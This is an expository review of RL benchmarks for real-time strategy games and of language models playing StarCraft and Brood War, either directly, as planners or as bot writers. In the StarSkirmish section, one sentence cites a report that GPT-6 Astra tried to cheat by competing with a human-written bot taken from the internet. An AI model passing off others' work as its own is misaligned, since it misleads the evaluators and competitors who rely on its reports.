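If an enemy always comes into range at step 12, a soldier can fire at step 12 without looking. This is called an *open-loop* policy.

Ellis and colleagues compared open-loop policies, which received only the time step and the soldier's number, with policies that received everything a soldier normally sees. They trained the policies with the learning methods MAPPO (PPO for teams) and QMIX (which combines the soldiers' individual values), using three runs each. They tried QMIX only on maps that MAPPO's open-loop policy had not completely solved.

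| Result of the open-loop policies | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO did as well as with full observations | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| MAPPO won often, but clearly less than with full observations | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither method learned a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor |

The names describe the armies. In 3s5z, each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots, and in 5m_vs_6m, five Marines face six.

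The open-loop policies also got some information from the mask that removes illegal orders, which all the policies used. A soldier can attack an enemy only when the enemy is in range, so a policy can give attack orders a high probability at every step and let the mask block them until an enemy arrives. The experiment shows that the clock and a list of targets in range are enough to win on many maps. That is still very little information for a benchmark meant to test play under partial observability.

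In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues hid all information about the soldiers and trained a network to predict the values QMIX had learned. On every map except 5m_vs_6m, the average error was below 12% of the mean value. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because a team that nearly always wins earns its rewards at about the same times in every match. A network can therefore predict the remaining reward from the elapsed time, even if the soldiers respond closely to what they see.

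### Random teams, random positions and restricted sight

SMACv2 makes it harder to replay a fixed plan:

- Each match draws its soldiers at random from three types per faction. A team of five can have 21 different mixes.
- Soldiers start in random positions. The two sides either mirror each other across the map, or the agent's team starts in the centre with enemies around it.
- Each type of soldier has its true sight and attack range from StarCraft II, with a minimum attack range of 2. In SMAC, all types had the same ranges.

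Open-loop policies did not learn a good strategy on any SMACv2 map. Policies with normal observations reached roughly even win rates when the teams were the same size, but they rarely won when their 20 soldiers faced 23.

These changes make it necessary to observe the battle, but they hide little from the soldiers. A soldier can see farther than it can shoot, so it sees every enemy it could attack, and the two sides start close together. SMACv2 therefore includes a harder version with restricted sight. The first soldier to spot an enemy can see it normally from then on. Each teammate has a probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy too, decided by a single random draw that holds for the rest of the match. Ellis and colleagues recommend $p = 0$. They also remove the action mask, because it would reveal which hidden enemies are in range.

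The soldiers can't send messages, so they have to use their teammates' behaviour to work out where to attack. With six soldiers against five, the agents came close to solving some battles when $p = 1$, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates when $p = 0$ and did little better when $p = 0.5$. Panda and colleagues note that the restriction comes from a random rule, whereas distance would hide the enemies on a larger map.

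### The same battles on a graphics processor

StarCraft II's engine runs slowly on ordinary processors. Rutherford and colleagues measured 83 steps per second in a battle with five soldiers a side. SMAX treats soldiers as discs on a flat plane and ran 10,000 such battles at once on one GPU, for a total of 2.7 million steps per second. With 27 soldiers against 30, the total fell to 190,000, so large armies still require much more computation, even in the simplified game. Training sped up much less than simulation, with a single run up to 31 times faster than with SMAC.

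SMAX leaves out shields, the slow healing of Zerg units and three types of unit with special rules. JAX, the software it runs on, needs arrays of a fixed size, so the number of agents can't change during a match. In a battle, dead units can keep their places and send orders that do nothing, but a game with an economy would have to reserve a place in advance for every unit the player might train.

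SMAX also has a better scripted opponent. SMAC's scripted soldiers walk to a fixed place and attack anyone they meet, so they often fail to chase enemies who run away. SMACv2's scripted soldiers are always given the positions of the agent's soldiers and pursue the nearest one, but they can keep switching between two targets at similar distances. SMAX's scripted soldiers search for enemies using only their own sight. When the teams are equal, the learning agents could win half the matches that don't end in a draw by copying this script, so a much lower win rate means that they have failed to learn something they could have learned.

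### Small games with an economy

In Deep RTS, workers gather gold, lumber and oil. By default, a unit takes 10 ticks to move one tile and 300 to construct a building. Researchers can remove these delays, turn on fog or make harvesting automatic to study one difficulty at a time. A two-player match lasts 600 to 900 ticks on a 10 by 10 map and 6,000 to 9,000 on a 31 by 31 map, so the final reward comes about ten times later on the larger map.

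Andersen and colleagues report that a deep Q-network, the method behind early successes in Atari games, beat a random player in over 70% of matches. This shows that the agent learned something, but not that it could beat an opponent with a plan. The project's code page, cair's *Deep RTS*, which lists its latest change as May 2023, describes the game as over 15,000% faster than alternatives such as StarCraft, or about 150 times as fast. The 2018 paper claims it is 50,000 times as fast as existing RTS games. Such ratios depend heavily on the games and settings compared.

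Lux AI keeps both the economy and large numbers of units. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) describes the first Lux AI game, in which hundreds of workers and city tiles need fuel to survive the night, and the only reward is for winning or losing. The player directs each unit's basic moves, many of which StarCraft's engine would handle. But Lux AI is turn-based, which removes much of the time pressure.

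The second season of the Lux AI Challenge used 48 by 48 maps. *Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game* (2023) describes an entry that used self-play to train one controller for all its units. The difficulties it lists include scarce resources, varied maps, and fleets that change in size and contain units with different possible actions. *Lux AI Challenge Season 2 NeurIPS Edition* specifies perfect information, so there was no fog of war.

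The third season hid part of the state, and each match consisted of five games, so an agent could explore in the first and use what it learned in the others. *Action assignment by minimum cost flow* (kuto_bopro, 2025) describes the ninth-placed entry, which imitated a leading team and estimated the hidden information. Its network scored actions across the map, and a separate algorithm assigned them to the units.

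*JUX*, a fast engine for the 2022 challenge, can run 20,000 games at once on an A100 GPU. It reaches a combined 363,000 steps per second with 100 units and 136,000 with 1,000. Even with 100 units, each game advances only about 18 steps per second, whereas a desktop processor running a single game managed 660. Running many games in parallel speeds up learning, but it doesn't help an agent that has to look ahead within one match.

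### Two-Bridge: a battle with a choice

Panda and colleagues argue that researchers with one machine lack a task between the mini-games, which simple agents can now solve, and the full game of StarCraft II. Two-Bridge is meant to fill this gap. A cliff divides the map, and units can cross it only by two bridges. The agent commands five Marines. The match ends in a win if one of them reaches a beacon or they kill all the enemies, and in a loss if all the Marines die or five minutes pass. The agent therefore has to choose a goal, find a route and commit to it.

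The game has nine versions, which combine three enemy counts (three, five or eight Marines) with three layouts (the beacon is closer, the enemy is closer, or both are about equally far away). Starting positions vary between matches. The enemies stand still until provoked, and there is no fog or economy. The agent receives a coarse map of the terrain and units, along with each Marine's health. A Marine can wait, move in one of eight directions or attack an enemy in range. With five enemies, each Marine has up to 14 actions, so the agent's five Marines have up to $14^5 = 537{,}824$ joint actions.

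Panda and colleagues trained PPO with one agent commanding all five Marines, and MAPPO and QMIX with one agent per Marine. They trained each method in three runs of 10 million steps on each version, all on a single workstation.

| Layout | Win rate during training | Final policies |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon and enemy equally far | Mostly below 60%, without steady improvement | Mostly ran out of time |
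| Enemy closer | Low and unstable | Mostly ran out of time; some lost in combat |
| Beacon closer | Clearer improvement, especially with MAPPO | Reached the beacon more often, but still often ran out of time |

Combat wins were rare even with five Marines against three. Panda and colleagues suggest that the agents fail to commit to either goal.

The rewards may contribute to this. Agents gain 25 points for reaching the beacon and 10 for killing all the enemies, and they lose 10 if all their Marines die and 15 if time runs out. But a match can last 600 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, so at the start of a match the penalty for running out of time is discounted to only $15 \times 0.99^{600} \approx 0.04$ points. The penalty for losing a fight after 100 steps is discounted to $10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7$. Ignoring the beacon and the shaped rewards for progress, an agent that would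 win less than about half its fights does better to wait. Training with a discount factor closer to 1 would show how much the discounting matters.

In earlier trials, agents controlling five Marines against three often won. Panda and colleagues later judged those results unreliable because the action mask, which listed the available attacks, revealed where the enemies were, so the agents didn't have to search for them. As in SMAC, the mask provided information as well as removing useless orders. Each trial run of 5 million steps took five to six days. The software also works less reliably on Linux, which most large GPU clusters use.

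### Do rankings and skills carry over?

The 2017 baseline agents offer the closest comparison between mini-games and the full game. The same three network designs did well on some mini-games, but none won a full match against the easiest built-in AI. Vinyals and colleagues trained a new network for each task, so the results compare designs and don't test whether skills transfer. One design idea carried over to the full game, since DeepMind described the part of AlphaStar's network that processes the list of units as similar to relational deep reinforcement learning.

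Rankings of learning methods differ even between closely related games. In SMACv2, QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, which was no better than training each soldier independently with PPO. In SMAX, MAPPO clearly beat independent PPO, and both did better than QMIX. In Two-Bridge, MAPPO and the central PPO agent did better than QMIX in the layouts where agents made clear progress.

These studies differed in more than the game they used. QMIX stores past matches in memory, which limited how many games Rutherford and colleagues could run at once on a GPU. Ellis and colleagues thought that MAPPO might overtake QMIX with more computation. A ranking of methods therefore also depends on the implementation and the training budget.

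There is some evidence that skills transfer between versions of the same small game. GridNet's network trained with five soldiers and then won with 20, although the unit types and orders stayed the same. In MicroRTS, Goodfriend's general network needed much less training to master a single map than a new network would have.

None of the studies described here moved a trained agent from a small game into full StarCraft II, or tested whether a ranking of methods from a small game held there. *Gigastep*, which introduces another very fast environment, acknowledges that simpler dynamics make it harder to transfer results to realistic tasks. Testing rankings directly would require training several methods many times in both games, and those runs take a lot of compute in the full game.

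### Many runs, weak opponents

Small games allow enough runs to tell methods apart. Suppose a method's win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With three runs of each of two methods, the standard error of the difference is

$$15\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}} \approx 12 \text{ points}$$

so a real improvement of 5 points would be lost in the noise. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points takes 72 runs of each method. A PPO run in SMAX takes about 10 minutes, so 72 runs would take 12 hours on one GPU. Cheap runs also make it practical to remove one part of a method at a time, as Huang and colleagues did with masks in MicroRTS.

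Researchers don't always use this advantage. Ellis and colleagues used three runs, and Xu and colleagues used five when they tested their 2025 method on SMAC and SMACv2. Rutherford and colleagues cite a review of 75 papers on multi-agent learning in which half used only one environment and another 30% used two.

Low computing requirements also let more people take part. Lux AI Challenge's *Welcome To Lux* reports more than 22,000 submissions from over 1,100 teams in the first season. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how to train agents for an RTS game within hours on a single GPU.

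The main objection to these games is that agents often learn to exploit a weak script. The Mini-RTS agent exploited an opponent that reacted only every 50 ticks, and SMACv2's scripted soldiers can still be drawn back and forth between two targets, even when starting positions are random. More runs can't correct this, because they only measure more precisely how well an agent exploits the script.

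A small game can still have a strong opponent. SMAX supports self-play, entrants in Lux AI compete against one another, and Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent learned to beat experts by playing against itself.

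## How well do language models play real-time strategy games?

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, can play a strategy game from written rules, without any training matches. Researchers use them in three ways:

- The model gives the orders itself during the match.
- The model makes a plan from time to time, and a faster program chooses the orders.
- The model writes a bot before the match and takes no part in play.

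### Models that give the orders

Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, reports 171 matches between language models in Brood War, the expansion of the original StarCraft. That is one match for every pair of 19 entrants, where an entrant is a model at one setting of reasoning effort (how much it works through before it answers). The table shows eight of them:

| Model and reasoning effort | Wins–losses | Actions per minute | Cost per match |
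|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, very high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| Claude Fable | 15–3 | 12.6 | $12.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, very high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12–6 | 10.5 | $20.78 |

Swerdlow judges that none of the models played beyond beginner level. He thinks a beginner who rushed with photon cannons (defensive towers built next to the enemy base) would have won every match. No human played in these 171 matches, so this is an expert guess, but the recordings support it. The models delayed getting better technology, sent soldiers into defended bases one or two at a time, and used their workers to fight in final defenses.

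The best entrant acted about once every 4.8 seconds, while AlphaStar averaged at least 200 actions per minute. Older models treated the match as turn-based, and their opponents destroyed them while they were still generating a response. Newer models sometimes treated it the same way. Sending a single worker to harass the enemy base was surprisingly effective, because the opposing model often spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond. In one 43-minute match, Grok 4.6 produced 11,138 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning but only six batches of commands, and it never built a soldier.

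Astra won more matches with more reasoning, but Sol did not. With 18 matches per entrant, a difference of two wins could easily be luck.

The GPT entrants often divided the work among several copies of the model, one each for the economy, production and the army. These copies exchanged little information, so the army copy sent each new soldier straight into battle while the others planned for a larger force.

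### When the game waits for the model

Pausing the game removes the time pressure and leaves the quality of the decisions. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *RTSGameBench*, did this in Beyond All Reason, an open-source game with larger armies and maps than StarCraft II. The model receives text and pictures, gives orders once per minute of game time, and can take as long as it likes over them. The engine finds paths and picks targets. The table gives win rates in percent against three levels of built-in AI, for the best of the eight models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and for people using the same interface:

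| Match | Gemini 3.7 Flash, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | People, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | 100 / 43 / 30 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Two against two | 83 / 40 / 20 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Three against four | 17 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 80 |
| Four players, each alone | 20 / 7 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 70 |

Four equal players would each win 25% of their matches, so a 20% win rate at the easiest level is only five points below an even share. But people won at least 70% of the time in every setting, so the interface doesn't prevent good play. Slow answers can't explain the gap either, because the game was paused while the model answered.

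Kim and colleagues also tested which parts of their agent helped. The model sorts its soldiers into groups and gives each group a series of commands, with conditions for moving from one to the next, so that the group can keep acting until the model's next turn. They played 30 matches with each version of the agent against the level 2 AI. The full agent won 43%, the version that gave single commands instead of a series won 13%, and the version without groups won 7%. These differences are large enough over 30 matches to show that both parts matter.

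A newer test, *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), pits language models against one another in a small game on a 32 by 32 grid. The game has fog of war, an economy and three basic kinds of soldier, each strong against one of the others and weak against the third. Each model runs its whole side through text, and its response time doesn't affect the match. In a tournament of 900 matches between 18 models, GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 matches and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 4.

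Misreading the game doesn't explain this spread. Artiles and colleagues asked nine of the models, including the highest and lowest ranked, 200 questions about real positions, and all nine answered at least 96% correctly. Without a clock, extra reasoning also helped more reliably than in Brood War, and 14 of the 18 models did best at the highest reasoning effort tested.

Astra won with much the same plan each time, which was to build an early army of marauders (one of the basic soldiers) and keep attacking. Three of its four losses were to Claude Fable 5.1, which built the soldier that counters marauders and used it well, though Astra won their other seven matches. The plan was predictable, but it was enough because opponents mostly couldn't carry out the counter.

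Advice from a stronger model can also help a weak model win. Artiles and colleagues had a stronger model read Haiku's practice matches against scripted bots and write a short handbook. Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament matches against Claude Sonnet 5, but with the handbook it won 55% of 20 matches. It won none with a handbook that the stronger model wrote from the rules alone. The handbooks that helped gave Haiku one concrete plan to follow, such as building six to eight workers and then a barracks. Haiku never beat Claude Opus 5, which adapted to its opponent.

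### The cost of a slow answer

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measured what a running clock costs. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six kinds of arcade game, and the same task can run with the game paused during each response or with the game carrying on. They compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took 19 seconds per response on average, with Jev, a "decision model" that picks from a list of options in about half a second. Scores measure progress towards a fixed target, from 0 to 100:

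| Game | GPT-6.1 Sol, paused | GPT-6.1 Sol, running | Jev, paused | Jev, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (dodging obstacles) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (timing wing flaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| **Average** | **43.9** | **1.5** | **28.3** | **13.5** |

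The ranking reverses when the clock is running. In Snake, the snake moves 1.5 times per second and Sol typically took 14 seconds to respond, so the snake had moved about 21 times before each order arrived, and the position the order was meant for no longer existed. Speed alone isn't enough, though, since none of the 13 models tested averaged more than 16.6 with the clock running.

None of these games is a strategy game, and in most of them a late move does immediate harm. An RTS player can make some decisions more slowly. Nineteen seconds is about 455 frames of StarCraft, which is far too long to wait when a soldier is under fire but short compared with the roughly three minutes that a player keeps to one strategy.

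Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios*, sped up a language-model agent that plays StarCraft II by cutting less informative details from the text it reads. In a battle with three Marines on each side, removing this step raised the response time from 0.5 to 1.4 seconds and lowered the win rate from 88% to 50%. In full matches against the level 2 built-in AI, the response time rose from 0.8 to 2.1 seconds and the win rate fell from 100% to 75%. Some of the drop may have come from the extra detail in the text rather than the delay. The full matches covered only the two easiest levels of the built-in AI.

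### A slow planner and a fast controller

One way round the delay is to leave the quick decisions to ordinary code. TextStarCraft II, which Weiyu Ma and others introduced in 2023, turned the game into text and let a language model choose high-level actions, such as training a unit or attacking, which code then carried out. The model summarised recent observations before it decided. With GPT-4 Turbo, this agent won 12 of 20 matches against the level 5 built-in AI. With the older GPT-3.5, it won about 8% of its matches at level 6.

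Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, kept this interface but gave the agent a memory of won matches. When the current situation resembles a stored one, the agent can reuse the stored action without calling the language model, which cut token use to 14.5% of the earlier agent's. With GPT-4 Turbo, the new agent won 75% of its matches at level 5, compared with 60% for the earlier agent, but 20 matches are too few to establish a difference. At level 6, its best result was 30%. The stored matches came from a rule-based bot that had beaten the level 6 and 7 AIs, so some of the agent's skill came from that bot.

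Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-Star*, split the work between two models. Jev chooses one command at a time, with a median response time of 0.42 seconds. GPT-6 Astra reviews the plan about once a minute and takes about 28 seconds to do so, while the match continues and Jev follows the previous plan. All the full matches were Protoss against Zerg on one map:

| Controller | Built-in AI | Result | Length of match |
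|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | Level 2 | No win within the time limit | 20:00 |
| Jev and GPT-6 Astra | Level 5 | Win | 13:28 |
| Jev and GPT-6 Astra | Level 6 | Win | 10:49 |
| Jev and GPT-6 Astra | Level 7 | Win | 12:48 |
| Jev and GPT-6 Astra | Level 7 | Win | 15:55 |
| Jev and GPT-6 Astra | Level 8 | Loss | 10:14 |

Two wins show that the system can beat level 7, the hardest AI that doesn't cheat, but not how often it would.

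Jev's match alone shows why a fast controller needs a plan. A second base costs 400 minerals, and the program lists only commands the player can currently afford. Jev kept buying cheaper things, and its stock never passed 335 minerals in any recorded request, so the second base never appeared on the list. Jev spent the whole 20 minutes on one base with up to 68 workers.

In one of the level 7 wins, the planner requested a second base at 1:34. The program then held back lower-priority purchases until the stock reached 400, and Jev ordered the base at 2:57. Plans also made the army's orders more consistent. Without the planner, Jev ordered an attack and then a retreat within two seconds on five occasions, which never happened in the four wins.

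Results in separate battles were poor. Jev alone won 3 of 105 battles, which covered 35 maps with three attempts on each. With a plan from GPT-6 Astra for each map, it won 7. The plans raised the share of enemy units destroyed from 16.5% to 37.7%, but on one map wins fell from two to one. Each battle paused until every soldier had its orders, so delay didn't cause the losses. Jev chose each unit's order separately, and 500 healing orders failed because the target was already receiving treatment. Soldiers also tended to keep attacking when they should have stepped back while their weapons recharged. The plans could set goals for the units but didn't coordinate their individual orders.

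Ma and colleagues caution that between the two versions they also improved the list of commands and the code that executes them. Comparing the level 2 match with the level 7 matches therefore doesn't isolate the planner's contribution.

This design divides command into levels as earlier agents did. GPT-6 Astra does the job of the controller in Pang and colleagues' agent or the strategist in MicroRTS, Jev chooses among actions similar to TStarBot1's macro-actions, and scripts direct the units. The MicroRTS executor learned to follow commands through training, but nobody trained either of JEV-Star's models for the game. Ordinary code enforces part of the plan by removing purchases from Jev's list, which is reliable but works only for the kinds of plan the designers wrote rules for.

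### Writing the bot before the match

A language model can avoid the time pressure of a live match by writing a bot beforehand. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a C++ bot that plays Protoss in Brood War. The model starts from a skeleton bot that only mines, and it can use two software libraries and the code of three demonstration bots. During the hour, it can also play practice matches and read reports of them. Each model does this five times, and all the finished bots play the same 13 opponents, ten of which are competitive bots written by people.

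GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall win rate, but it won only about 19 of its 270 matches (7%) against the three strongest opponents, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The one-hour limit is severe, since people have had years to work on such bots. However, McPheeters notes that real tournaments are harder than this test, which used three two-player maps.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice matches it played against strong bots. Astra began playing them early in the hour, while its own bot was still losing. Luck also mattered. The best and worst of Gemini 4 Argon's five bots were 18 percentage points apart. How the models are run can also change the ranking. In *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, September 2026), all the models ran in the same software at a lower reasoning effort, and Astra was level with Claude Opus 5.5. In v0.2, each model ran in its own company's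 software at the highest effort available, and Astra was well ahead.

The models in v0.2 had no internet access, so they could not get a human-written bot online. Lane (2026) reports in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* that GPT-6 Astra tried to compete at StarCraft using such a bot in early October.

Language models have written bots that beat every built-in AI in StarCraft II. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave each model the game's low-level interface, an empty file and no stated time limit, then tested each finished bot in 16 matches on unseen maps and starting conditions. Against the level 7 AI, Claude Opus 4.8's bots won no matches, Claude Fable 5's won 59% on average, and GPT-6 Astra's three bots won 12, 16 and 16 matches. Against level 10, the strongest cheating AI, Fable's bots won no matches and Astra's three won 16, 5 and 12.

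One session shows how the models improved their bots. A bot had barely won a match before time ran out. The model repeated the match with extra logging and found that the army was "attacking" without any record of where the enemy's buildings were, so it wandered about. The model added a systematic search of the map, and the bot then won the same match in a third of the time. Fog had also hidden the last buildings from Pang and colleagues' learned battle policy, but here the model fixed the problem with a few lines of reasoning and one new routine instead of more training.

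Results varied between sessions, from 5 to 16 wins. A bot's strength also depended on the opponent the model had practised against. Astra's best bot from practice against the level 10 AI won 59 of 60 matches across all ten levels, but its bots from practice against the level 7 AI won at most one match in six against level 10. The models also did not always submit their best bot. About 12 minutes into one session, Astra had a bot that won all 16 matches, but it finished with one that won 12.

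### Compared with trained agents

| System | Preparation for the game | Speed in play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 971,000 human matches, then 44 days on thousands of chips | 0.37 seconds between decisions | StarCraft II: above 99.8% of ranked players |
| TStarBot1 | About 7 million matches on 1 GPU and 3,840 CPU cores | One decision every 32 frames | StarCraft II: 81% against level 10 |
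| JEV-Star | No training matches | 0.42 seconds per command, 28 per plan | StarCraft II: 4 wins at levels 5 to 7, 1 loss at level 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra, playing directly | No training matches | 4.8 seconds between actions | Brood War: 18–0 against other models, at beginner level |
| GPT-6 Astra's bots, StarSkirmish | One hour of writing and practice | No model calls | Brood War: 7% against the three strongest bots |
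| GPT-6 Astra's bots, Compiled Agency | One session of writing and practice | No model calls | StarCraft II: 33 of 48 against level 10 |

Almost all of AlphaStar's cost came from training, whereas JEV-Star needed no training but costs about $3.71 in model fees per match. At that price, the 7 million matches that TStarBot1 learned from would cost about $26 million, so an agent of this kind can't learn by playing on that scale. The fees also help explain why some of these studies include so few matches. A hand-written bot, once finished, has no training costs or model fees.

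Language models that have played no training matches may still have learned about StarCraft, because the text they are trained on probably includes guides to the game and the code of published bots. The amount of human knowledge they draw on is harder to establish than it is for AlphaStar, whose human training data is known.

Playing strength is the hardest thing to compare, because none of these studies tested a language-model system against AlphaStar or TStarBot1. The built-in AI is the closest to a common opponent in StarCraft II, but the maps, factions and versions of the game differ, and JEV-Star's matches began with a non-standard number of workers. Beating the built-in AI also doesn't reliably show how well a system would do against people, as TStarBot1's losses to human players showed. A fairer test would be easy to arrange in Brood War, since StarSkirmish's opponents are fixed and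 any trained agent that connects through BWAPI could play them too.
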